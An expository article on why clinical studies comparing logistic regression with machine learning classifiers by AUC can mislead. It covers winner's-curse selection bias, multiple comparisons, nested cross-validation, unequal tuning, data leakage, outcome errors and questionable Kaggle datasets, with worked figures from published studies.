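Suppose five algorithms have the same true AUC, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the five errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the smallest is equally far below. The winner's estimated AUC is therefore about 0.023 too high on average, and the expected gap between the best and worst estimates is about 0.047. Each algorithm has a one-in-five chance of coming first, so a new sample of patients would usually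 produce a different winner.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simpler version of the argument that does not need the normal distribution. If each of five independent estimates is as likely to be too high as too low, all five are too low only once in 2⁵ = 32 times. In the other 31, the best score is too high.

In practice the algorithms share their test patients, so their errors are correlated. The ranking and the average bias in the winner's score depend only on the part of the error specific to each algorithm, not on the part they all share. If the errors have a correlation of r, the specific part has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(1 − r), so both figures are also multiplied by √(1 − r).

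| Equally good algorithms | Gap between best and worst, r = 0 | Winner's excess, r = 0 | Gap between best and worst, r = 0.9 | Winner's excess, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

Small clinical studies often have standard errors of about 0.04 rather than 0.02, which roughly doubles every figure in the table. In the haematoma study from Novi Sad, the standard error was about 0.038. With that error, the best and worst of six equally good classifiers would differ by 0.030 on average if their correlation were 0.9, and by 0.017 even if it were 0.97. The six in the study differed by at most 0.015, so chance alone could easily have produced the whole ranking.

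Selection inflates the winner's score most when the algorithms are equally good. If one algorithm is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of errors in the scores, and picking it adds no bias. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which concerns models that predict the properties of chemicals, similarly notes that the bias may be negligible when a researcher compares only a few stable models.

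### Ten algorithms and 45 possible comparisons

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features*, studied 601 postmenopausal women at a Beijing hospital whose ultrasound scans showed a thickened womb lining. They trained ten classifiers on 420 of the women and tested them on the other 181, of whom 28 had cancer or a precancerous change. Logistic regression had the highest AUC, 0.906, and CatBoost had the lowest, 0.866. The researchers used DeLong's test to compare logistic regression with each of the other nine.

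| Logistic regression compared with | Lead in AUC | P | P × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.28 |
| CatBoost | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.39 |
| XGBoost | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| LightGBM (another boosting program) | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.91 |
| The other five | 0.009 to 0.038 | 0.217 to 0.444 | 1 |

Three of the nine P-values are below 0.05, but Li and colleagues do not report a correction for multiple comparisons. None of the three remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P-value by the number of comparisons. The nine tests are correlated because they all involve logistic regression and the same patients, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Dunnett's method allows for this correlation but still requires a gap of about 2.7 standard errors for significance, and the largest here was 2.2. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which only limits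 the expected share of false positives among the significant results, gives an adjusted P-value of 0.13 for all three.

Nine comparisons is the right count only if the researchers chose logistic regression in advance. Ten algorithms form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs, and picking the winner from the results in effect compares them all. If the ten algorithms are equally good and all pairs are equally correlated, the chance that at least one pair differs "significantly" is about 63%. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/45 = 0.0011.

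It is not entirely clear which number applies, because the paper gives two accounts of how logistic regression was chosen. According to the introduction, it was the primary classifier, chosen before any outcome analysis because it is stable with few malignant cases. According to the results section, it was selected as the final model because of the comparison. In either case, the spread in AUC is about what chance would produce. The nine gaps have an average standard error of about 0.017, so ten equally good classifiers would be expected to spread over 3.08 × 0.017/√2 = 0.037. The actual spread was 0.040.

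Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, warned machine learning researchers about this problem. In his example, a study compared 14 variations of algorithms with a default classifier on 11 datasets, which makes 154 comparisons. With no true differences, one would expect 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)^154 = 0.9996

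and keeping that chance at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0003 for each comparison.

Salzberg extended the argument to comparisons that never appear in the paper. He regarded every adjustment to an algorithm as a separate experiment, so a researcher who tries ten combinations of settings would need a P-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Few researchers keep count. Chance findings also arise across research groups. If 100 groups compare two equally good algorithms, about five will find a significant difference, and those five are the most likely to publish. Checking their results requires new data, because dividing the same data differently is not an independent test. This applies to clinical research too, since many groups use the same public registries.

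### Tuning on the patients used for testing

Tuning can give flexible algorithms an advantage unrelated to how well they predict. Suppose an analyst tries 50 combinations of settings for XGBoost, cross-validates each on the full dataset and reports the best AUC. Plain logistic regression has nothing to tune, so it gets one attempt. If all 50 combinations are equally good, and the part of the error specific to each combination's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.006, the best AUC will be about 0.013 too high. XGBoost will then lead by about that much even if logistic regression is equally good.

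Varma and Simon measured this bias on simulated data in which the measurements were unrelated to the classes, so the true error rate was 50%. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random "gene" measurements, and tuned two classifiers by cross-validation. The cross-validated error at the best settings averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine and 37.8% for the other classifier. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

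Selecting variables on the full dataset causes a similar problem. A predictor with no real effect may be associated with the outcome by chance among the patients later used as test cases. If the analyst uses those patients' outcomes to choose predictors, the chance association counts as predictive performance. Varma and Simon note that with thousands of candidate predictors, this can produce error estimates close to zero even when there is no real difference between the groups.

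Such leakage often helps flexible methods most, because they can make more use of the leaked information. A common example is oversampling before splitting the data. Analysts add copies of patients with the event to balance the two outcomes, and copies of one patient can then end up in both the training and test sets. A random forest can memorise that patient, while a logistic regression with a few coefficients cannot. Li and colleagues avoided this by resampling within each fold.

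Nested cross-validation prevents the leakage by repeating the tuning and variable selection inside each training part. With 200 patients and five folds, the analyst tunes the algorithm and selects variables by cross-validation within 160 patients, measures the AUC on the other 40, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

1. Set aside one fold of 40 patients.
2. Divide the other 160 into five inner folds and use them to cross-validate all 50 combinations of settings, with variable selection repeated each time.
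3. Train one model on all 160 patients with the best settings.
4. Test this model on the 40 patients set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other four outer folds and average the five AUCs.

This requires fitting 5 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 1,255 models, which takes little time for a dataset of this size. XGBoost's 50 settings are now compared only on the inner folds, so trying more settings does not inflate the reported AUC. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone described the same procedure before it had its current name, and distinguished cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it.

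In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed the optimism. For one classifier, it gave an average error of 54.2% on the random data, slightly above the true 50%. They attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a larger training set cannot help when there is nothing to predict. The leave-one-out bias described earlier is a more likely explanation, since they used leave-one-out for the outer folds.

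### Correcting the winner's score

Nested cross-validation gives a fair AUC for each algorithm, but choosing the highest of these AUCs reintroduces the bias. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, compared the bias from choosing an algorithm with the bias from choosing its settings. They took gene measurements from two cancer studies and shuffled the diagnoses so that the genes could not predict them. They then cross-validated 124 variants of ten classification methods.

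In the colon cancer data, the median error over all variants was 43%, but the best variant typically had an error of 31%. Always guessing the more common diagnosis would give 35%. When the researchers fixed the number of genes and the way of selecting them, the best result still had an error of 34%, so choosing among the methods caused most of the bias. In the prostate cancer data, the best variant had an error of 41%, while the same guessing strategy gives about 49%. The bias should be smaller in a typical clinical table because such a table has fewer predictors and far fewer variants.

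With the real diagnoses, the lowest error in the colon data stayed at 12% to 13% whether Boulesteix and Strobl used 60% or 95% of the samples. Each classifier gets worse with less data, but its estimated error also varies more, which lowers the minimum. Here the two effects roughly cancelled out. A small study can therefore produce a winner that looks as good as one from a larger study, even though the model is worse.

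The most reliable correction is to test the winner on patients whose data were not used to choose it. Boulesteix and Strobl recommend this whenever the sample has roughly 150 patients or more. That threshold seems too low for a small AUC gap, because setting aside 30% of 150 patients leaves only 45 for the final test, which gives an unbiased but very imprecise AUC. To confirm the winner's lead as well as its score, researchers also have to test the runner-up on those 45 patients.

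Another option is to choose the algorithm inside the inner folds, like any other setting. The resulting AUC describes the whole procedure of trying five algorithms and keeping the best, which may choose XGBoost in three outer folds and logistic regression in two. Boulesteix and Strobl were wary of this in 2009 because of the computing time and because the result is hard to interpret. Computing time is now a minor concern for a few hundred patients. The result is still hard to interpret, since such an AUC supports using the final model but does not rank the algorithms.

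They also suggest shuffling the outcomes, repeating the entire comparison and reporting the best result on shuffled data next to the real one. For the colon data, the report would give a lowest error of 31% with shuffled outcomes and 11% with the real ones. This shows how much of the apparent performance could come from searching, but it does not give a corrected AUC for the winner.

A bootstrap correction accounts only for the steps it repeats. Li and colleagues refitted their logistic regression model on 1,000 bootstrap samples, repeating the selection of image features and clinical variables each time. This lowered the model's AUC on the training data from 0.904 to 0.847. They did not repeat the choice among ten classifiers, so if they chose logistic regression for its results, 0.847 may still be slightly too high. The AUC of 0.906 on the test set is about 1.8 standard errors above 0.847,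 which suggests that the test patients happened to be easier to classify than average. Easier patients would have raised the AUCs of the other nine classifiers too.

### Choosing the analysis after the results

Researchers make many other choices that can change which algorithm wins. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer survival on 18 datasets. They varied which datasets to include (nine options), which performance measure to use (two), how to fill in results when a method failed to run (four) and how to combine results across datasets (four). Together, these choices gave 288 defensible analyses.

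Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, reached third place even though it ignores all information about the individual patient. Ten methods also came last or nearly last in at least one analysis. Nobody would run all 288 analyses, so the researchers also improved each method's rank one choice at a time, as someone hoping for a particular result might. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and most methods needed no more than two changes.

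The choice of datasets and performance measure affected the rankings most. Rankings varied less under the measure that, like the AUC, depends only on how patients are ordered. A clinical study with one dataset must still choose an outcome definition, a way to handle missing values, a random seed and a number of folds, although it has no results to combine across datasets.

Published AUCs show signs of such choices. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUC values, including confidence limits, from abstracts in the PubMed database. If researchers reported whatever they found, a histogram of the estimates should be smooth. Instead, the histogram had too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Many textbooks and papers use these thresholds to label a model "acceptable",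 "good" or "excellent".

The pattern remained when White and colleagues kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which accepts negative results, so journals' preference for high AUCs probably doesn't fully explain it. The researchers list a dozen ways to push an AUC over a threshold, including trying different kinds of models and choosing the best random seed, and note that some people do this without realising it is a problem. The histogram cannot show how much each practice contributes or which papers are affected.

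### Unequal effort

Even with a clean test set and an analysis fixed in advance, a comparison can favour the algorithm that received more work. Suppose the risk of death is high at both very low and very high body temperatures. A logistic regression with a single linear term for temperature estimates almost no effect, because the two ends cancel out. A boosted tree model such as XGBoost splits the range twice and captures both. Logistic regression could capture them too with a squared term or a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces). XGBoost's lead would be useful evidence that the curve matters, but not that logistic regression cannot fit it.

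Boosting finds curves automatically, which is a fair argument for using it when the analyst would never have added the curve to a logistic regression. But this supports a narrower claim, that tuned boosting beats logistic regression as people often use it.

Comparison studies often use logistic regression in its plainest form. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data. Only seven examined nonlinear effects in logistic regression, and only eight mentioned interactions. Sixteen converted all continuous predictors into categories for logistic regression, which discards information.

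Machine learning did not always get careful treatment either. Of the 28 studies with random forests, seven used the default settings and only seven clearly described their tuning. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that cancer studies from 2019 reported tuning for 12 of 39 ensemble models, such as random forests and boosting, and for four of 42 regression models. Some of that difference is expected, since ordinary regression has no settings to tune. The ensembles also had less data per candidate predictor, with a median of 1.7 events compared with 8 for regression.

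The endometrial study shows how a design can favour logistic regression. Li and colleagues reduced the ultrasound images to a single score, using a penalised logistic regression fitted to the same training patients. They also used logistic regression to choose the two clinical predictors, bleeding and body mass index. The ten classifiers received only these three inputs, so tree methods could not find nonlinear patterns in the original image features. To address the shortage of malignant cases, the researchers used weights for logistic regression but resampling for the tree ensembles. Logistic regression may still be the best choice for these patients, but the comparison would have been fairer if each algorithm had started from the same 80 candidate image features.

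### What 282 comparisons showed in 2019

Christodoulou and colleagues used five signalling items to judge whether each comparison was fair. They rated the risk of bias as low only if the comparison was clearly free of all five problems.

| Signalling item | Comparisons with the problem, or unclear, out of 282 |
|---|---|
| Unclear or biased validation | 119 (42%) |
| Continuous predictors cut into categories for one side only | 44 (16%) |
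| Variables selected from the data for one side only | 39 (14%) |
| Different candidate predictors | 14 (5%) |
| Correction for rare outcomes on one side only | 5 (2%) |

"A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for ..." compared AUCs on the logit scale, where logit(AUC) = ln[AUC/(1 − AUC)], because an AUC cannot exceed 1. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the 137 at high risk, machine learning averaged 0.34 higher (0.20 to 0.47).

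To translate 0.34 into AUC, suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75. The logit of 0.75 is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and adding 0.34 gives 1.44, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.81. That advantage of 0.06 is larger than most of the gaps in the tables discussed so far, and it disappeared in the comparisons that met all five criteria. At a higher starting AUC, the same 0.34 is a smaller gain, raising 0.90 only to 0.93.

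The review does not prove that unfair treatment caused the whole advantage. Studies with poor methods may also have differed from the others in their patients, predictors or sample sizes. Many comparisons counted as high-risk because the paper was unclear, not because the reviewers found an error. In 27 studies, the reviewers could not tell which data had been used for tuning. But three studies clearly selected their results, reporting machine learning results only for the best models.

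An average difference of 0.00 also does not show that the algorithms are equivalent. If one method has an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for the other runs from 0.71 to 0.78, which is consistent with an average advantage of 0.03 in either direction. The average also includes single classification trees, which did worse than the other machine learning methods. Individual datasets could differ from the average by much more.

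The most common objection is that the review covers the wrong data and outdated methods. It excluded images, signals and other high-dimensional data, where machine learning has its clearest advantages, and its search ended in August 2017. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, and only 16 of the 71 studies used boosted trees. These objections limit the conclusion to ordinary clinical tables from that period. The review has only weak evidence for larger numbers of predictors. Seven studies with more than 100 predictors contributed 23 comparisons, with a median AUC difference of −0.005, but all 23 were at high risk of bias.

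### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Later reviews have not settled the question. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* combined 14 studies and found pooled AUCs of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning. The difference in logit(AUC) was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is not significant, but the interval includes both the 0.00 and the 0.34 of the 2019 review. Three quarters of the 14 studies were at high risk of bias.

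Other reviews compare models from different studies, and their rankings conflict.

| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach cancer surgery | Machine learning 0.846 (two models), regression 0.775 (four models), P = 0.094 |
| *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, on stroke treatment | Regression 0.83 on average (0.78 to 0.87), machine learning 0.81 (0.65 to 0.98) |
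| *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models*, on pancreatic cancer | Neural networks ahead of logistic regression, and logistic regression ahead of random forest |

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) covers more than 18 categories of disease and finds typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for gradient boosting. As the paper notes, these figures cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the disease, sample size, predictors and validation method also differ between studies. A comparison on the same patients is stronger evidence if each algorithm gets the same treatment.

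The algorithms have also changed since 2019. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, on emergency and intensive care data. These neural networks learn from a very large number of other tables before they see the clinical data. They performed close enough to XGBoost that boosted trees no longer win everywhere. The 2019 review does not cover such models, so its average is not a reason to dismiss them.

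Careful comparisons of older methods can end in a near tie. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) covers 48 studies of fertility treatment, and boosted trees were the selected model in 21. The reviewers traced the highest AUCs to causes such as reporting training results as test results or using predictors known only after treatment. When Goyal and colleagues used data from a British registry and removed every field recorded after egg retrieval, a neural network had an AUC of 0.794 and logistic regression had 0.791.

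## Whether a gap comes from the algorithm or from the data

Suppose a random forest leads logistic regression by 0.03 in AUC, and the lead holds up in a valid test with enough patients. A common explanation in a paper's discussion section is that the forest's design lets it capture curves and interactions that a plain regression misses. That explanation is correct only if four things are true.

1. The forest ranks new patients from this population better than the regression does.
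2. Both algorithms got the same patients, the same information about them and the same care in tuning.
3. The outcomes and predictors in the database describe what happened to real patients, and doctors would know the predictors at the moment of prediction.
4. A forest without the feature in question would lose its lead.

A significance test only addresses whether the forest is better, and equal tuning removes one source of unfairness in the comparison. Neither corrects bad data, because a wrong diagnosis stays wrong in every fold. The claim that the forest's design caused the gap usually has the least support. A forest differs from a regression in several ways, because it fits curves, finds interactions, averages hundreds of models and is barely affected by extreme predictor values. Its AUC reflects the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show on its own which of them helped.

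### The highest AUC that the data allow

If two patients have the same predictor values, any fitted model gives them the same predicted risk, even if only one of them goes on to have the event. The predictors therefore limit the AUC that any algorithm can reach. Ranking patients by their true risk given those predictors gives the highest possible AUC.

Suppose the predictors can only sort 1,000 patients into three groups.

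| Group | Patients | True risk | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Middle | 300 | 15% | 45 | 255 |
| Low | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |

An algorithm that puts the groups in the right order correctly ranks every pair in which the event comes from a higher-risk group than the non-event, which is 80 × 730 + 45 × 475 = 79,775 pairs. Pairs within a group are ties and count half, which adds 16,475. The total is 96,250 out of 150 × 850 = 127,500, for an AUC of 0.755. Logistic regression and a random forest can both reach this AUC, but neither can be expected to exceed it on new patients. Suppose a blood test splits the high-risk group into 100 patients with a risk of 70% and 100 with a risk of 10%. The highest expected AUC then rises to 0.790 for every algorithm that uses the test. This gain of 0.035 is larger than most of the gaps between algorithms in published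 tables.

Several algorithms may have almost the same AUC because they have all reached the highest AUC the data allow. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and another gradient boosting program ranked patients almost equally well. The paper attributes this to the main predictors, age and body mass index, having a roughly log-linear relationship with hypertension. Because logistic regression assumes this pattern, the tree-based algorithms have little room to improve on logistic regression. The paper also cites a near tie between XGBoost and logistic regression in large Korean and Japanese cohorts, where a shortage of patients is a less likely reason.

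*Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults receiving treatment for HIV, found a similar near tie, with logistic regression slightly ahead. It offers a different explanation, that machine learning may need large datasets and extensive tuning before it shows much benefit. If that is right, the flexible methods had not reached their best possible performance, and data from more patients would have improved it.

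All the algorithms can also fail for the same reason. If a drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease, and the dataset has nine such patients, no algorithm will learn this reliably. The same happens if a researcher drops an important predictor before training. We would expect equal AUCs in each of these cases, so they don't show which one occurred. If the AUCs rise with more training patients, the algorithms had not reached the best AUC possible with those predictors. If the AUCs rise only when a new predictor is added, the old predictors were the limit.

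*Risk prediction of 30-day mortality after stroke using machine learning* (2022) used a national British registry to compare a four-variable reference model with 30-variable models. It concluded that machine learning slightly outperformed the other 30-variable models, but that its potential gain over careful statistical models was modest. It also stressed the value of collecting more detailed clinical data. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, similarly call for a shift from debating models to improving data.

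### Errors in the recorded outcome

A flaw in the data changes the order of the algorithms only if some of them can exploit it, or suffer from it, more than others. Random errors in the outcome mostly leave the order alone. Let α be the share of recorded events that were really non-events, and β the share of recorded non-events that were really events. If the errors have nothing to do with the predictors, a fitted model's AUC against the recorded outcomes is

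measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With α = 10% and β = 5%, the factor is 0.85. A true AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.755, one of 0.78 becomes 0.738, and even a perfect model reaches only 0.925. The gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.017, which makes it harder to detect, but the better model is still ahead. (This formula covers errors among the test patients. Errors among the training patients can hurt a flexible algorithm more, since it may fit them one by one.)

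Errors that depend on the patient are worse. Suppose three of six patients have diabetes, but one of the three never had a blood test, so the database lists that patient as healthy. Model A ranks all three diabetic patients at the top, with the untested one first. Model B ranks the two tested diabetic patients at the top, then a healthy patient, then the untested diabetic patient, then the other two. Against the true diagnoses, A has an AUC of 9/9 = 1.00 and B has 8/9 = 0.89. Against the database, which has two events and four non-events, A has 6/8 = 0.75 and B has 8/8 = 1.00. The worse model scores higher against the database because it ranks patients by who gets tested as well as by who is ill. Testing may depend on age, symptoms and clinic in a complicated way, which a flexible algorithm is better able to learn.

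Vague outcome definitions are common in some fields. *Machine learning—enhanced baseline risk prediction models for cancer therapy related cardiac dysfunction* reviewed nine studies that predict heart damage from cancer treatment and found imprecise outcome definitions in six.

### Coarse predictors and missing values

Recording a predictor coarsely limits how well any algorithm can perform, and it can also remove a real difference between algorithms. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* lists age, serum albumin and the time a catheter stays in place as predictors with nonlinear effects. A regression with one linear term for each predictor can misfit these effects, which gives tree-based models an advantage. But if the database records age only as "under 65", "65 to 79" and "80 or over", a regression with a separate coefficient for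 each band can fit any pattern across the bands, and the trees lose that advantage for age. The same two algorithms could therefore differ in AUC at a hospital that records exact ages and tie at one that records only age bands.

Missing values can carry information. Doctors order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues lack oxygen, mostly for patients they are already worried about. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a lactate result, and 30% of them die, compared with 5% of the other 800. Knowing only whether each patient was tested would then predict death with an AUC of 0.72.

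XGBoost can use the absence of a lactate value without any work by the analyst. At each split on lactate, it learns from the training data which branch to use for patients with no value. Logistic regression needs a number for every patient, and analysts often fill in the median of the measured values, which makes 800 untested patients look like typical tested ones. XGBoost's lead then comes from how missing values are handled, not from the ability of trees to model complex biology. Adding a yes-or-no predictor for "lactate measured" to the regression would show how much of the lead this accounts for. Whether lactate was measured is a legitimate predictor if doctors' habits stay the same, but it may be of little use at another hospital.

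### Duplicate patients and predictors that reveal the outcome

If a patient appears twice in a dataset, a random 70/30 split puts the copy of a test patient into the training set 70% of the time. A flexible algorithm can memorise the copy. Suppose a fraction d of the events in the test set have copies in the training set, and the algorithm consequently ranks them above every non-event. If those patients were otherwise typical, the AUC rises from A to

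A + d × (1 − A)

With A = 0.80 and d = 0.10, the AUC is 0.82. The AUC of a logistic regression with ten coefficients hardly changes, so duplicates alone can create a gap of 0.02.

This much duplication is plausible. *Multiclass Diabetes Dataset*, a cleaned version of a public table of 1,000 people, omits 174 duplicates found in the original. They made up 18% of the diabetic people (154 of 844), 25% of an intermediate class labelled "predict-diabetic" (13 of 53) and 7% of the non-diabetic people (7 of 103). An algorithm that memorises copies would therefore gain more on diabetic people than on non-diabetic ones.

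Preparing the data before splitting it, as with the oversampling described earlier, can have a similar effect. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites an audit of medical machine learning papers that put the resulting AUC inflation at up to 0.05, enough to reverse rankings. The audit covered synthetic oversampling and predictor rescaling, both done before the split. Rescaling leaks very little information about any individual patient, so the larger effects presumably came from oversampling.

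Predictors recorded after the outcome, or used to make the diagnosis, are more harmful because they look like excellent predictors. Doctors can diagnose diabetes if glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a measure of average blood sugar over two or three months, is at least 6.5%, or if fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A model that predicts diabetes from these two measurements largely reproduces the diagnostic criteria.

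| Patient | HbA1c | Fasting glucose | Diabetes by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 5.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.2% | 7.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.4% | 6.9 | No |

A tree classifies all three patients correctly with two splits. A plain logistic regression adds the two measurements with fixed weights. To rank patient 1 above patient 3, it must weight HbA1c at least 9.5 times as heavily as glucose. To rank patient 2 above patient 3, it must weight glucose at least six times as heavily as HbA1c. No fixed weights can do both, so the tree performs better. Here the tree's lead comes from its design, and every premise about the algorithms holds. But the tree has only recovered a rule that doctors already know, which doesn't show how well it would identify people who will develop diabetes in five years.

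### Too few events for a flexible method

Flexible algorithms have more to learn from the data, so a small dataset usually harms their performance more than that of simpler algorithms. In the classic study, *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) drew training samples of different sizes from populations based on three real patient cohorts and measured optimism, the amount by which a model's AUC on its training patients exceeds its AUC in the full population. Logistic regression became stable at about 20 to 50 events per candidate variable, while random forests, support vector machines and neural networks still had high optimism with more than 200.

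The 2014 results are good evidence for distrusting a flexible model's training AUC, but weaker evidence about which algorithm is better at a given sample size. A model with high optimism can still predict well for new patients, as the random forest in the hypoxic hepatitis study did. The results therefore don't prove that a forest needs ten times as many patients as a regression to predict well, although people often cite them as proof of this.

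*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* suggests that small samples and overfitting likely explain why AUCs varied much more among machine learning models than among regression models. That is plausible, but the AUCs came from different studies, so differences between their patients could also have widened the range.

### Two popular datasets with no known patients

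These are all flaws in data presumed to come from patients. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, for which nobody can confirm that. Both are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for sharing data and practising machine learning. The researchers checked them against nine items on data origin from the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, such as where, when, why and how someone collected the data. Both scored zero, according to Gibson's university (QUT, 2026). Even so, the researchers found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built clinical prediction models on these datasets.

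The stroke dataset had warning signs that were easy to find. *Stroke Data*, a copy of its description, lists the source as confidential and restricts the dataset to educational use. Хусаинов (2026), in the Russian medical news report *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, describes other signs that the researchers saw in the values themselves.

| | Stroke dataset | Diabetes dataset |
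|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,110 rows, 12 variables | exactly 100,000 rows, 9 variables |
| Missing or repeated values | only 0.3% of values missing, almost all of them body mass index | 6,939 rows that exactly repeat another |
| Odd patterns | glucose values shift abruptly after a certain range of patient numbers, and ages stop at 82 | nearly 30,000 people with a body mass index between 27 and 28, and only 18 combinations of glucose and HbA1c |
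| Undefined outcome | no distinction between strokes from a blocked vessel and strokes from bleeding | no distinction between type 1 and type 2 diabetes |

No single item here proves fabrication. For example, two people could share a row by coincidence in a table with so few distinct values. According to Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), the preprint described the data as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The published abstract concludes more cautiously that the data's authenticity could not be verified. The difference hardly matters for a clinical study, since the person using the data must be able to show that they are real.

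Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that studies gave conflicting accounts of where the stroke data came from. Some named clinics in Bangladesh, another named clinical volunteers, and another named the consulting firm McKinsey.

Many of the models were meant for use on patients. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cited another. One paper described plans to use its model at an Indonesian hospital, and another described deployment in a local heart clinic. These are the papers' own statements, so they don't show how many patients the models affected. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that 11 more models had been made into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online. Practical recommendations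 appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers.

Journals had retracted seven of the papers by July 2026, according to QUT. But the stroke dataset was still online and researchers were still using it, Retraction Watch reported in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. The dataset Kaggle removed was a different one, a collection of face photographs that included celebrities. One preprint from July justified using the stroke data on the grounds that more than 100 papers had already done so, a figure it took from the research that had exposed the problem.

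In total, 86 review articles cited the models that Gibson and colleagues identified. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review comparing algorithms, included ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used health records and two that used disease registries. If the same algorithm wins in ten studies, a reader may count ten confirmations, when all ten studies could have analysed the same dataset. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* guards against this by recording separately which studies reuse a public benchmark, so that repeated analyses of the same data don't count as independent replication.

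A larger dataset makes the ranking more precise, which makes the problem harder to notice. With 100,000 rows and events in a tenth of them, the gap between two fixed models with AUCs near 0.80 and a correlation of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.001, so a lead of 0.005 would be highly significant. But if a program generated the rows, the lead depends on how it did so, and the ranking may be reproducible yet contain no information about patients. Trees will tend to win if the program assigned diabetes to everyone above a cut-off, while logistic regression will tend to win if it used a logistic formula.

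Data like these are acceptable for demonstrating a method if the paper limits its claims accordingly. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 1,000 public records with 12 variables, including sweat chloride, the percentage of sickled red blood cells and expression of a breast cancer gene. Few clinics would measure all of these in the same patients. The paper states that the records may be real, partly synthetic or fully synthetic, and uses them only as a benchmark.

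### Designs that can separate the two

A researcher can test whether the algorithm or the data matters more by running several algorithms on several versions of the same patients' data. The invented example below gives AUCs for nine combinations of algorithm and data version.

| Algorithm | 4 predictors | 30 predictors | 30 predictors, diagnoses checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
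| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The mean AUCs are 0.72, 0.79 and 0.81 for the three versions of the data, and 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78 for the three algorithms. In a two-way analysis of variance, the squared deviations from the overall mean total 0.0138. Differences between versions of the data account for 0.0134 of this, or 97%, and differences between algorithms account for 0.0002. The other 0.0002 comes from the interaction, which is how much the gaps between algorithms change from one version to another.

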